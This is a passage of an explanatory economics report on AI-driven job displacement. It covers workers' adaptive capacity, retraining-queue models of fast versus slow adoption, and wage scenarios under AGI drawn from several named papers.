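Manning and Aguirre put the four components on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations. They then compare the ranking with an existing measure of exposure, which estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that language models could greatly speed up but doesn't predict whether employers will cut jobs.

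Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that the quarter of workers most exposed to AI comprises 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt to job displacement, such as financial analysis and web development. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and about 86% of them are women. The remaining 4.5 million fall in between.

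The size of the vulnerable group differs between versions of the research.

| Version | Occupations covered | Highly exposed workers | Better placed | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in the introduction to the conference book | not given | not given | not given | 7.2 million |
| Abstract of the book chapter, undated | 300 | 34.7 million | 23.9 million | 3.3 million |
| Working paper, January 2026 | 356 | 37.1 million | 26.5 million | 6.1 million |

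The 7.2 million figure comes from *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The introduction dates the research to 2025, so the figure probably comes from the draft presented that September. The 6.1 million figure is very likely newer than the 3.3 million, because it comes from a larger sample and the GovAI page for the paper still gave it in November 2026. The undated chapter abstract probably comes from an older draft, although the book is dated 2026.

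Manning and Aguirre don't explain the increase. The larger sample must account for some of it. But the vulnerable group grew by 2.8 million while the number of highly exposed workers grew by only 2.4 million, so some occupations already in the sample probably changed category too.

The total can change by millions depending on whether a few large occupations fall below the cut-off. In the January version, the 6.1 million people work in ten occupations, and about five million of them are general office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries. The 2.5 million office clerks rank at the 22nd percentile, just inside the bottom quarter, and receptionists are just outside it at the 30th. Raising the cut-off to include receptionists and three smaller occupations would bring the total to about 7.4 million.

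The general pattern is more reliable than the total. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) reproduced the paper's central finding using public data on 388 occupations. But the index has not been checked against what happens to workers displaced by AI, and Papanikolaou argues that its weights should reflect how much each component helps people after a job loss. His own research found no systematic link between age and the losses caused by labour-saving technologies, which casts some doubt on including age. High earners also have more income to lose. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cited, displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for those who had dropped out of high school.

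### What if many occupations shrink at once?

Most of the evidence behind the index comes from local job losses, when other employers were still hiring. Manning and colleagues warn that if AI affects related occupations at the same time, the number of available jobs may matter more than a worker's savings or skills.

Their concern applies especially to the workers who look best placed. Web designers score highest on the index, partly because their skills suit many other jobs. Web developers, software testers and marketing managers score close to the top, and all of them are in the most exposed quarter. The index treats such occupations as possible destinations for one another. It adjusts for official job projections to 2034, but those would be a poor guide if AGI arrived before then. AI might be shrinking all of the dozen or so occupations that would suit a web designer.

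An AI shock could be easier to absorb than the China shock because it would be spread more evenly across the country. The vulnerable occupations employ between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers in nine tenths of American urban areas, so few towns would lose their main source of income. Displaced workers would have fewer unaffected places to move to, but this may matter less because few people moved away from the towns that Chinese competition hit.

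Recessions are the best evidence of what happens when jobs become scarce everywhere. Between 2005 and 2007, 3.6 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, and 67% were back in work by January 2008. Between 2007 and 2009, 6.9 million did, and only 49% were working in January 2010. More displaced people had found work than before, about 3.4 million compared with 2.4 million, but the number who had lost jobs had grown much faster.

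Each worker's financial losses also increased. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs and calculated the present value of their losses over 20 years. The average loss was 1.4 years of previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%.

By making the economy richer, an AI boom could increase spending on care, building and other work that still needs people, whereas in a recession people spend less, so employers everywhere cut back. Strong demand can move workers into new jobs quickly. Between 1945 and 1947, the American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to under two million, yet unemployment stayed at around 4%. The rate stayed low partly because many women left the labour force after the war. It also helped that most of the veterans were young and that employers had years of unmet demand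 to satisfy. An economy with plenty of jobs that people can learn quickly could probably absorb far more displaced workers than the recession figures imply.

The main difficulty may be getting displaced workers qualified for new jobs. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that the American economy will create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but estimates that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations. Only about one in seven of them could move into growing work with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

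If 11 million workers changed occupations over ten years, 1.1 million would move each year. Manning expects a slow transition. He told Route Fifty in *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) that such technologies take decades to reach their full productivity benefits. But if employers made the same cuts in three years, about 3.7 million people a year would need new occupations. Only around 1.6 million of the 11 million could switch with little or no retraining. A displaced clerk retraining as a registered nurse would need at least two years for the shortest common degree, even if she could start the day she lost her job.

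## What happens when automation outruns retraining?

A nursing college that admits 50 students a year can take every displaced clerk who applies if no more than 50 lose their jobs each year. If 500 lose their jobs at once, the last of them wait nine years to start, and many will give up long before that.

Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* applies this idea to a whole economy. Its model fixes how much work AI eventually automates and varies only how fast employers adopt AI. In the main comparison, shortening the transition from 14.6 to 4.4 years raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force from 8.0% to 26.0%.

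### How the queue forms

AI eventually automates 35% of all work in the model, and employers have already completed a tenth of that when the clock starts. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow while few employers use AI, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when few are left to convert. If *a* is the share of eventual adoption reached so far and κ is the speed,

yearly increase in *a* = κ × *a* × (1 − *a*)

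The length of a transition is the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. This is 14.6 years when κ is 0.3, 4.4 years when κ is 1, and 2.2 years when κ is 2.

Automating one worker's worth of tasks displaces one worker, so the share of the workforce displaced each year is 35% of that year's increase in *a*. In total, 31.5% of the workforce lose their jobs, whatever the speed of automation. Doubling the speed halves the time this takes and doubles the peak in yearly job losses.

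Displaced workers then join a queue for new work. The model calls this retraining, but it covers every route back into a job. If *U* is the number of people in the queue and *Z* is the economy's capacity,

people returning to work per year = *Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26 × *U* ÷ *Z*))

*Z* is the adjustment capacity, called *A* earlier. When the queue is short, people return to work after nine or ten months on average. As the queue grows, the number returning each year approaches *Z* but never exceeds it, so each person waits longer. The table applies the formula to a workforce of 160 million, roughly the number of employed Americans, with a capacity of 4.2 million a year.

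| People in the queue | Returning to work per year | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1 million | 11 months |
| 5 million | 3.3 million | 18 months |
| 20 million | 4.2 million | 4.8 years |

Everyone who gets through the queue moves into the same sector, which employs 65% of the workforce at the start. Its wage falls by roughly two thirds of a per cent for each 1% increase in its workforce. By this formula, the wage ends up about 22% lower after the 14.6-year transition but only 18% lower after the 4.4-year one. The faster transition lowers wages sooner because retrained workers arrive closer together, but wages end up higher than in the slower one because so many people give up before reaching the sector. Rising wages in the surviving jobs could therefore be a sign that many workers have given up.

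People in the queue also get a chance to leave the labour force, on average once every 3.4 years. This might be a disability benefit for someone in their forties, or early retirement for someone older. They leave if the money and free time are worth more to them than staying. Staying is less attractive when the queue is longer or the destination wage is lower. Each exit shortens the queue for everyone else, which partly limits the congestion.

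### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work eventually automated | 35% | Assumption |
| Capacity | 2.63% of the workforce a year | Assumption, set equal to the peak of the 14.6-year transition |
| Rate of return with no congestion | 1.26 a year | About 90,000 spells of federally funded training in the United States |
| Lasting exit in the 14.6-year transition | 8.0% of displaced workers | January 2024 survey of displaced American workers |
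| Effect of job prospects on exit | see below | Extensions of unemployment benefits in 2007–11 |
| Value of time outside work | 58% of earnings | Experiment that offered job applicants different wages and hours |

Only the 26.0% is a prediction, because Levy Yeyati chose the settings for the exit decision so that the slow transition would reproduce the survey's 8.0% rate. He counted people as having left if they were out of the labour force and had either claimed unemployment benefits or done some paid work since losing their job. He did not count anyone still searching. The rate was 4% for workers aged 20 to 34, 6% for those aged 35 to 54 and 18% for those aged 55 to 67.

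A simpler count in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 13.1% of all Americans displaced between 2023 and 2025 out of the labour force in January 2026. Some of them would have retired anyway, and others may return. Neither survey follows people over time, so neither can show whether people who leave the labour force stay out.

The evidence on how people respond to worse prospects is thinner. Robert Valletta studied people who had been unemployed for at least six months and found that ten extra weeks of benefits lowered their monthly chance of leaving the labour force by about half a percentage point, from 9.3%. Levy Yeyati assumes that a quarter of such exits last. His formula values the ten weeks of benefits at only about four weeks' pay, mainly because he assumes benefits replace about half of earnings, and partly because some people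 stop being unemployed before using them all. Four weeks' pay is 0.6% of his estimate of the value of an average displaced worker's remaining career.

The model extends this small response to much larger changes. With its standard settings, if the value of staying in the queue falls from 80% to 70% of that career value, the share of people who take a chance to leave rises from 3% to 92%. Real workers differ in savings, health and attachment to work, so they would probably respond more gradually. The robustness checks vary how often chances to leave arise and how many exits last, but all use the same kind of curve. So the 26.0% could be well off even if the rest of the model is right.

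### When does displacement pass capacity?

The paper gives equations for displacement but not the dates when displacement exceeds retraining capacity. The table shows dates calculated from those equations, for the standard capacity of 2.63% of the workforce a year and for double that.

| | 14.6-year transition | 4.4-year transition | 2.2-year transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly displacement at the start | 0.9% of the workforce | 3.2% | 6.3% |
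| Yearly displacement at the peak | 2.6%, in year 7.3 | 8.8%, in year 2.2 | 17.5%, in year 1.1 |
| Above 2.63% a year | never; touches it at the peak | from the start to year 4.6 | from the start to year 2.7 |
| Above 5.25% a year | never | from month 8 to year 3.7 | from the start to year 2.3 |

In the 4.4-year transition, displacement exceeds the standard capacity for 4.6 years, during which employers displace 28.6% of the workforce. The economy can bring back at most 12.1% in that time, so at least 16.5%, or 26 million people in a workforce of 160 million, must still be in the queue or have left the labour force. In the 2.2-year transition, the minimum is 37 million after 2.7 years. Doubling the capacity lowers these minimums to about 10 million and 26 million.

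The 4.4-year curve passes the standard capacity when employers have completed only 8% of eventual adoption and AI does less than 3% of all work. This happens just before the model's starting point, so the model begins with the transition already over capacity. The labour market can therefore be falling behind even when AI does only a small share of work.

None of these transitions is a forecast. In the February version of the paper, Levy Yeyati used surveys of AI adoption to give a range for κ of 0.3 to 0.6, which corresponds to transitions of 14.6 to 7.3 years. In the 7.3-year transition, displacement stays above the standard capacity from month 9 to year 6.6. The 4.4-year transition is faster than the survey-based range, so it is better read as a test of what would happen if AGI sped up adoption.

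### How large a productivity gain would justify the speed?

At the standard capacity, the 4.4-year transition drives 26.0% of displaced workers out of the labour force, or about 13 million people in a workforce of 160 million. The 14.6-year transition drives out about 4 million. Halving the capacity raises the share to 45.3% in the faster transition and 24.4% in the slower one.

Both transitions end with the same amount of automation and the same productivity, but the faster one brings the gain about six years sooner on average, according to the adoption formula. Levy Yeyati asks how large the gain would have to be for its earlier arrival to outweigh the harm to workers. He counts as harm both the future earnings lost by people who leave and the earnings that everyone in the queue loses while waiting.

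Measured by market output, AI would have to raise labour productivity by 12.0% between the start and full adoption. Extra exits account for 8.1 percentage points of this, and extra time in the queue, nearly all of it due to congestion, accounts for another 3.8.

The welfare measure also counts the free time people gain when they leave work, which they can use to look after grandchildren or rest. In the model, this time is worth 58% of lost earnings, so only 42% of the exit cost remains and the break-even gain falls to 7.2%. The measure counts no free time for people still in the queue because they are busy training or searching.

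| Capacity, % of the workforce a year | From 14.6 to 4.4 years: welfare | From 14.6 to 4.4 years: output | From 4.4 to 2.2 years: welfare | From 4.4 to 2.2 years: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% | 11.0% | 17.5% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| 0.66 | 8.1% | 14.5% | 8.5% | 14.4% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% | 7.8% | 13.5% |

The break-even gain rises as capacity shrinks, then falls again. It falls because, at very low capacity, the queue is so slow that many people give up even in the 14.6-year transition, so speeding up adoption does less additional damage. The lower break-even gain therefore doesn't mean that very low capacity is good.

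Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three estimates of AI's effect on productivity: 1.4%, based on the hours that workers report saving, and 4.1% and 9.4%, based on low and high OECD scenarios. Only the 9.4% estimate is high enough to justify the 4.4-year transition on the welfare measure at the standard capacity, and none is high enough on the output measure.

But these gains are oddly small for an economy that has automated 35% of all work, and with AGI they could be far larger. In the GATE formula, automating 30% of tasks could raise the economy's labour input by up to a fifth, even if tasks are very hard to substitute and every displaced worker stays idle. An economy that came near that limit would easily pass both tests. The tests also give no extra weight to the people who lose their jobs, so a fast transition could pass both tests while 13 million people left the labour force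 and the gains went to others.

Most of the robustness checks barely change the 7.2% threshold. A different formula for congestion gives 7.4%, and making it easier for the destination sector to absorb workers gives 7.7% to 8.0%. If capacity grows by 5% a year, the threshold is still 6.5%, because capacity grows by only about a quarter during a 4.4-year transition. Valuing free time at 30% of earnings raises the threshold to 9.5%, and valuing it at 72% lowers it to 6.1%. The amount of automation matters most, with a threshold of 3.8% if AI eventually automates 25% of work and 9.9% if it automates 45%.

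The February version of the paper argued that there is a single best speed of adoption and that markets always exceed it. The November version is more modest. It compares particular speeds, and whether the faster one is worthwhile depends on the size of the gain and the state of the queue.

### What does one layoff cost other workers?

Each additional layoff makes everyone else in the queue wait slightly longer. Economists call this a *congestion externality*, because neither the employer nor the new arrival bears the delay this causes others. Similarly, a driver who joins a traffic jam notices his own lost time but not the seconds he adds to everyone else's journey.

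Levy Yeyati calculates that one extra layoff at the peak of the 14.6-year transition costs workers a total of 2.51 years of average earnings, discounted to the start of the transition. The person laid off bears 1.22 years of this, and the other 1.29 fall on everyone else in the queue. The cost to others would be 0.31 years with double the retraining capacity and 1.85 years with half.

These costs arise even though displacement in that transition never exceeds capacity. The paper's figures imply that about 3.4% of the workforce is in the queue at the peak, and each person returns to work at about half the normal rate. Comparing yearly displacement with capacity is therefore a lenient test, since an economy can pass it and still have a badly congested labour market.

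The cost of an extra layoff also depends on when it happens. At the peak, it costs others 1.29 years of earnings, but five years later it costs them 0.46. Discounting alone would have lowered that cost only to about 1.06 years. The total cost to workers falls from 2.51 years of earnings to 1.22.

Suppose an employer can replace a worker now, at the peak, or wait five years. Waiting would save workers a total of 1.29 years of earnings. If replacing the worker now would gain the employer an extra half-year of earnings, it will do so, even though waiting would be better overall. Even an employer that fully compensated the person it laid off would ignore the cost to other workers, which waiting would reduce by 0.83 years of earnings. The calculation assumes that wages stay fixed in the sector workers move to, and that society gains no more from earlier automation than the employer does. Competition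 might pass some of the gain on to customers, which would strengthen the case for automating sooner.

Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation* (2025), reach a similar conclusion without a queue of this kind. In their model, displaced workers move slowly into new jobs and can't borrow much, so they cut their spending when their incomes are lowest. Firms ignore this and automate too much. Retraining queues and limited borrowing would probably compound each other, since workers in a longer queue would have to live on their savings for more months.

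### Is the assumed capacity realistic?

Nobody has measured how many displaced workers an economy can reabsorb in a year. The standard capacity of 2.63% is simply the minimum that the slow, 14.6-year transition requires, so it can't be evidence that such a transition would be safe.

US employers displaced about 7.4 million people between 2023 and 2025, counting recent hires as well as long-serving workers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found 67.6% of them working in January 2026. That means about 1.7 million people found work for each year of displacement, compared with the 4.2 million a year that the model assumes is possible. Many more might have found work if more had needed jobs.

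The last deep recession was a harder test, displacing 14.9 million workers in 2007–09, or about 5 million a year, according to EPI's *Number of displaced workers, total and long-tenured, 1999–2011 (in millions)*. That was roughly 3.5% of employed people, above the model's standard capacity. Re-employment fell sharply among long-serving workers, and was still only 56% for those displaced in 2009–11, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of displaced workers* (2012). These figures are consistent with a limit near 2.63%, but they can't establish one, because employers had also cut back on hiring.

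Ordinary job loss has recently run at about 2.5 million a year, or 1.5% of the workforce. If the 2.63% retraining capacity has to serve these workers too, only 1.1% is left for people displaced by AI. Even in the 14.6-year transition, displacement exceeds that within the first year.

Formal retraining makes up a tiny part of the assumed capacity. The main federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, less than a hundredth of that capacity. Nearly everyone else would have to find work through their own search, an employer's training or a course they paid for themselves. The main limit may therefore be the number of suitable vacancies. More formal training would help only where jobs exist and people can't get them because they lack a qualification.

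Capacity also depends on who joins the queue. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, models older workers as more likely to give up and less likely to complete retraining, so an ageing workforce copes worse with the same speed of automation and the same institutions. *Too fast to adjust* uses age to value lost earnings, but all workers in its queue behave alike and don't age while they wait.

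### Are the destination jobs safe?

In the model, automation never reaches the sector that workers retrain for. Wages there may fall, but everyone who completes retraining gets a job there and keeps it. In practice, a bookkeeper who retrains as a payroll specialist might find that AI has taken over payroll by the time she finishes. She would then join the queue a second time, and the model doesn't include these repeat entries.

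AI could also compete with people for the openings. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for the same vacancies as people. AI applicants need no time to search, so they take the available openings. They displaced people at every price in the simulation, even when they cost as much as a person. This result depends on AI being able to do the advertised jobs, so it applies much better to office work than to nursing or construction. Where it does apply, there would be fewer openings for displaced workers just as their numbers grew.

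Having only one destination also hides bottlenecks between occupations. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) uses US job changes between 2010 and 2017 to map how workers move among 464 occupations, then simulates a wave of automation that leaves the total number of jobs unchanged. Unemployment still rose substantially for about a decade, and was roughly 25% higher than if workers could move freely between occupations. Some vacancies stayed open for long periods while many people competed for others.

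Workers' options for moving to other occupations made a large difference. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides had the same estimated risk of automation, but long-term unemployment rose by 19% among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides. Even people whose jobs AI can't do, such as childcare workers, may suffer if many displaced workers can do those jobs. A single national capacity figure can therefore look adequate even when one group of workers has almost no other jobs to move into.

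### Could new work absorb more people?

The November model leaves out new kinds of work, so its results are too pessimistic if AI creates many new jobs for people. The February version adds them in an extension, where Levy Yeyati finds that creating new tasks faster supports wages in the destination sector and reduces exit. But if AI creates only a few new jobs, wages still fall once those jobs are full, however quickly they appear. Some people leave even when wages hold up, because they still have to get through the queue.

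In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), simulated unemployment rises towards half the workforce when AI creates no new tasks and most of the displaced labour becomes unemployment. If new tasks keep pace and less of the displacement turns into unemployment, the rate settles between 10% and 20% after a higher spike during the transition. Both results depend on assumptions about work that doesn't exist yet, so the range is more informative than either result alone.

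Demand is also missing, and it could push in either direction. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, point out that displaced workers are customers too. In their illustrative example, AI does a $100 worker's job for $30, saving the employer $70. The displaced worker replaces only $30 of the lost income. Since workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales, far less than the $70 it saved.

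All ten firms face the same incentive, so they automate more than is best for their combined profits. With these numbers and very many competitors, they would automate twice as much as is best. A longer queue would make this worse, because displaced workers would replace less of their income and spend less. Lower sales could then reduce hiring, leaving fewer jobs for those workers. But the basic model assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. If they spend some of it there, the loss is smaller but doesn't disappear.

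AI could instead raise demand by making people richer. The November model adds the productivity gain at the end and leaves out any jobs it might create in the destination sector. The February version has a fuller wage formula, but Levy Yeyati omits its output term and acknowledges that this overstates both the fall in wages and the number of exits. With that term included, if total output rose by 20%, the destination wage would fall by about 12% in the slow transition instead of 22%. Much of the harm therefore depends on whether the gains from AI are spent on work that people still do.

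### What if AI automates far more than 35%?

With AGI, and later with robots, the share could be far higher. The displacement formula gives a simple rule for the shortest transition that never exceeds capacity:

shortest transition in years = 1.1 × share of work automated ÷ yearly capacity

This gives 14.6 years, the length of the slow transition, for 35% of work and a capacity of 2.63% a year. It gives about 38 years for 90% of work, or 19 with double the capacity. If employers tried to automate 90% of work in 14.6 years, displacement would exceed the standard capacity from month 4 until after year 14.

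At that scale, the destination sector would start with only a tenth of the workforce. If everyone displaced eventually moved into it, it would have to grow ninefold, and the model's wage formula would cut pay there by about 77%. The formula wasn't meant for so large a change, and it leaves out any extra demand from a much richer economy. But it shows why faster retraining wouldn't be enough by itself, since people could get through the retraining queue quickly and still earn very little.

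## What happens to wages if AI can soon do nearly all work?

When few tasks remain for people, wages depend mainly on how scarce human labour is in those tasks and on what it costs to replace a person with a machine. Even if every displaced clerk could retrain as a home carer within a week, no employer would pay a carer more than a robot that could do the same job would cost.

### The race between automation and capital

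*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks human work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity, the amount of computing power a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below an automation frontier, which moves up the ranking as technology improves. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task people can do. In the model, workers switch tasks instantly and at no cost, so better retraining couldn't remedy a fall in wages.

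Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 460 machines, and a machine does as much of an automated task as one worker would. If machines can do 61 of the tasks, each of those gets seven or eight machines, while each of the other 39 gets fewer than three workers. People are the bottleneck, so an extra worker is worth much more than an extra machine. If machines can do 90 tasks, each of those gets about five machines, while each of the other ten gets ten workers. Some workers are then more useful on automated tasks, where they earn only what a machine earns. Since anyone can switch tasks, everyone's wage falls to that level.

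Automation therefore pushes wages both ways. It makes the economy more productive, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. Building more machines raises wages again by making people relatively scarce. Korinek and Suh assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, which gives

output = *q* ÷ (*f*² ÷ *K* + (1 − *f*)² ÷ *L*)

Here *f* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers and *q* is a productivity constant. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. The formula applies only while *K* ÷ *L* is greater than *f* ÷ (1 − *f*). Otherwise, people are no longer scarce, and the wage is *q*.

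The table applies the formula to the model's starting values, in which machines already do 61% of tasks and workers earn 66% of national income. The starting wage is 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with capital unchanged | Wage with ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 209 |
| 70% | 83 | 317 |
| 80% | 44 | 490 |
| 90% | 36 | 468 |
| 95% | 36 | 182 |
| 99% | 36 | 36 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

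With enough capital, wages can rise for a long time while machines take over more and more tasks. At full automation, no amount of capital can keep wages up, because people are no longer scarce in any task. Weak links, meaning essential tasks that other tasks can hardly replace, don't prevent this collapse, because the point at which people stop being scarce depends on the numbers of machines and workers, not on how essential each task is. Wages can even fall more steeply when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with abundant capital and tasks that can hardly replace one another, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

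In the column with unchanged capital, further automation already lowers wages. Kausik (2026), however, estimates that more automation would still raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. This estimate covers the next steps in automation from those economies' current state, so it is consistent with wages collapsing later.

### How soon could wages fall?

In the March 2024 version of their paper, Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The dates for AGI come from Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

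| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
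| Bout of automation | Most go quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows as capital builds up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

After wages collapse, they are about 36% of their starting level, in an economy that doubles in size every four years. In the aggressive scenario, machines can do 92% of tasks after four years. To keep labor scarce at that point, the economy would need more than two and a half times its starting capital.

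The same formula shows how fast capital must grow for wages to end up where they began.

| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Capital needed, relative to today | Yearly growth needed over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| Three quarters | 3.6 times | 90% | 29% | 7% |
| Nine tenths | 9.2 times | 203% | 56% | 12% |

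An economy that could easily handle a 20-year transition might have no chance of building enough in two.

If some tasks always remain for people, wages can recover once capital catches up, as they do after the bout of automation. The recovery takes roughly six years, so a 58-year-old worker might retire before it comes. In the long run, wages depend on how quickly the set of human tasks shrinks. With Korinek and Suh's settings, wages grow forever if that set takes more than about four years to halve, and they grow fastest if it takes about eight. Wages can keep growing despite such fast automation because capital in the model eventually grows by 18% a year, which is possible only in an economy where machines do most of the work of building machines.

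Two extensions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If machines also automate research, technology improves faster and *q* rises, so wages can grow again even after a collapse. But if a tenth of income goes to resources in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but don't combine them in one model.

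### What is a worker worth when computing power can do the job?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks how much computing power it takes to replace each kind of worker. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all economically valuable work, including physical jobs done by computer-controlled machines, with a finite amount of computing power. Using AGI for a particular job may still be too expensive.

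He divides work into *bottlenecks*, which have to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Energy production and science are plausible bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. AI eventually moves into every bottleneck, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy. People can still work alongside it, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the long run, someone who competes with AI earns

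wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

Suppose the computing power needed to handle a call-centre agent's hardest calls rents for $12 an hour, and the computing power for her routine calls rents for $1. She ends up taking the hard calls and earning $12 an hour. A worker in a supplementary job that AI doesn't do earns less than the AI would cost, because otherwise the employer would automate the job.

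The formula implies that more efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower wages. If the computing power AI needs for every task halves, each unit of computing power produces twice as much and is worth twice as much, so a worker's wage stays the same. Her wage falls only if AI improves faster at her work than at other work. But it stops rising with the economy, and as computing power keeps growing, the share of national income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

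Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, they would stay outside the zone only if their work was worth at least as much as it would be inside.

This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computers or other capital, so wages begin at what people can produce by themselves. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with plenty of machines to help them. If they moved to a zone without AGI, they would have to rent those machines at the price the AGI economy would pay, which is about three times the starting price. Korinek and Suh's wage at full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation at all. Both models therefore imply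 that AGI leaves workers as a group no poorer than they would be without machines, though they could still be much poorer than they are today.

The path to that point depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when they have enough computing power for it, and Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and wages jump up or down. People with skills that AI still lacks earn a large premium, but they lose it suddenly when AI learns the last of those skills.

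Restrepo's figures suggest that computing power would stay scarce for a long time. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10²¹ operations a second, citing an estimate for early 2023, and that of the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all those computers would equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. New chips explain only part of the difference. If Chan and colleagues' estimate is even roughly right, AI needs far less computing power for a job than the brain comparison implies, and a fast takeoff could bring sudden wage losses in office work.

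### Could full automation raise wages?

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that economic theory alone can't settle the question. Full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers workers' share of it, and the wage depends on which effect is larger. One of his examples is equivalent to

output = (√*K* + √*L*)²

In this example, machines can produce everything without people, but each still makes the other slightly more productive. If capital (*K*) and labor (*L*) are both 1, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With 100 times the capital and the same labor, output is 121 and the wage is 11. Workers' share of output falls from 50% to 9%, yet they earn more than five times as much. In Korinek and Suh's model, more capital can't raise wages this way at full automation, because a machine and a worker are then perfect substitutes.

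Even if robots are perfect substitutes for human workers, Trammell shows that wages could settle at a high or a low level, depending on how much capital a robot takes to make. Robots need buildings, vehicles and tools just as people do. If robots are cheap, they multiply faster than this equipment, so each worker has less of it to use. Suppose the average worker has $150,000 of equipment and capital earns a third of all income. With technology otherwise unchanged, Trammell's formula implies that wages eventually halve if a robot costs $37,500, stay the same if it costs $300,000, and double if it costs $2.4 million.

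Wages are less likely to rise this way in a fast transition, because robots that are cheaper than workers from the start always lower wages in this example. At today's prices, a robot is cheaper than a worker only if it takes less than $300,000 of capital. Nobody would build the $2.4 million robot until the economy had far more capital and wages had already doubled.

Trammell also disputes how far wages fall in Korinek and Suh's calculation. He says they make machines and workers perfect substitutes while arbitrarily holding another parameter fixed, and that an equally reasonable choice could give any other wage. The March 2024 model works somewhat differently, reaching full automation by raising the share of tasks that machines can do. But its wage level still depends on the assumption that a unit of capital does exactly as much of every automated task as a worker. The 36% figure is therefore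 much less reliable than the general result that human labor stops being scarce.

Wages could also fall even if machines are not perfect substitutes for workers. Many robots might leave each person with less land and fewer minerals to work with. Trammell thinks this effect is weak, because only a small share of income goes to natural resources today. Investors might also move their money from tools that help people to machines that work alone. For instance, a farmer might stop buying tractors with seats and buy only driverless ones. If machine-only production improves much faster than the tools people use, wages can fall towards zero.

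### Do jobs disappear gradually or all at once?

The models discussed so far treat the economy as one large pool of tasks, but people lose jobs at particular firms. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examines how human and AI firms compete. It distinguishes AI's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate, which determines how well it works in large teams.

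Their main example has six coders who write badly, six writers who code badly, and two coordinators who do both badly but make teams work better. A product needs both code and text, so a balanced team of coders and writers is nearly three times as productive per person as a team of only one type. Human teams can therefore compete with AI that is better than the average person. When AI first matches average human ability, the specialists' pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, but employment figures would not reveal these cuts because all 14 people keep their jobs.

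From there, people can lose their jobs in two ways:

- **Gradual replacement within firms:** a firm employs both people and AI. As AI's task skills improve by about 10%, the firm cuts its human specialists from 4.6 to none, a little at a time.
- **Sudden replacement by other firms:** people work in human-only firms. AI's task skills stay the same, but its coordination improves from 0.80 to about 0.85, where 1 would let AI firms grow without becoming less efficient. AI-only firms can then undercut the human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

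The first pattern occurs when people and AI are most productive together, and the second when they are most productive apart. Imas and colleagues show that an economy can move from one to the other as AI improves, so a few years of slow job losses wouldn't rule out a sudden drop.

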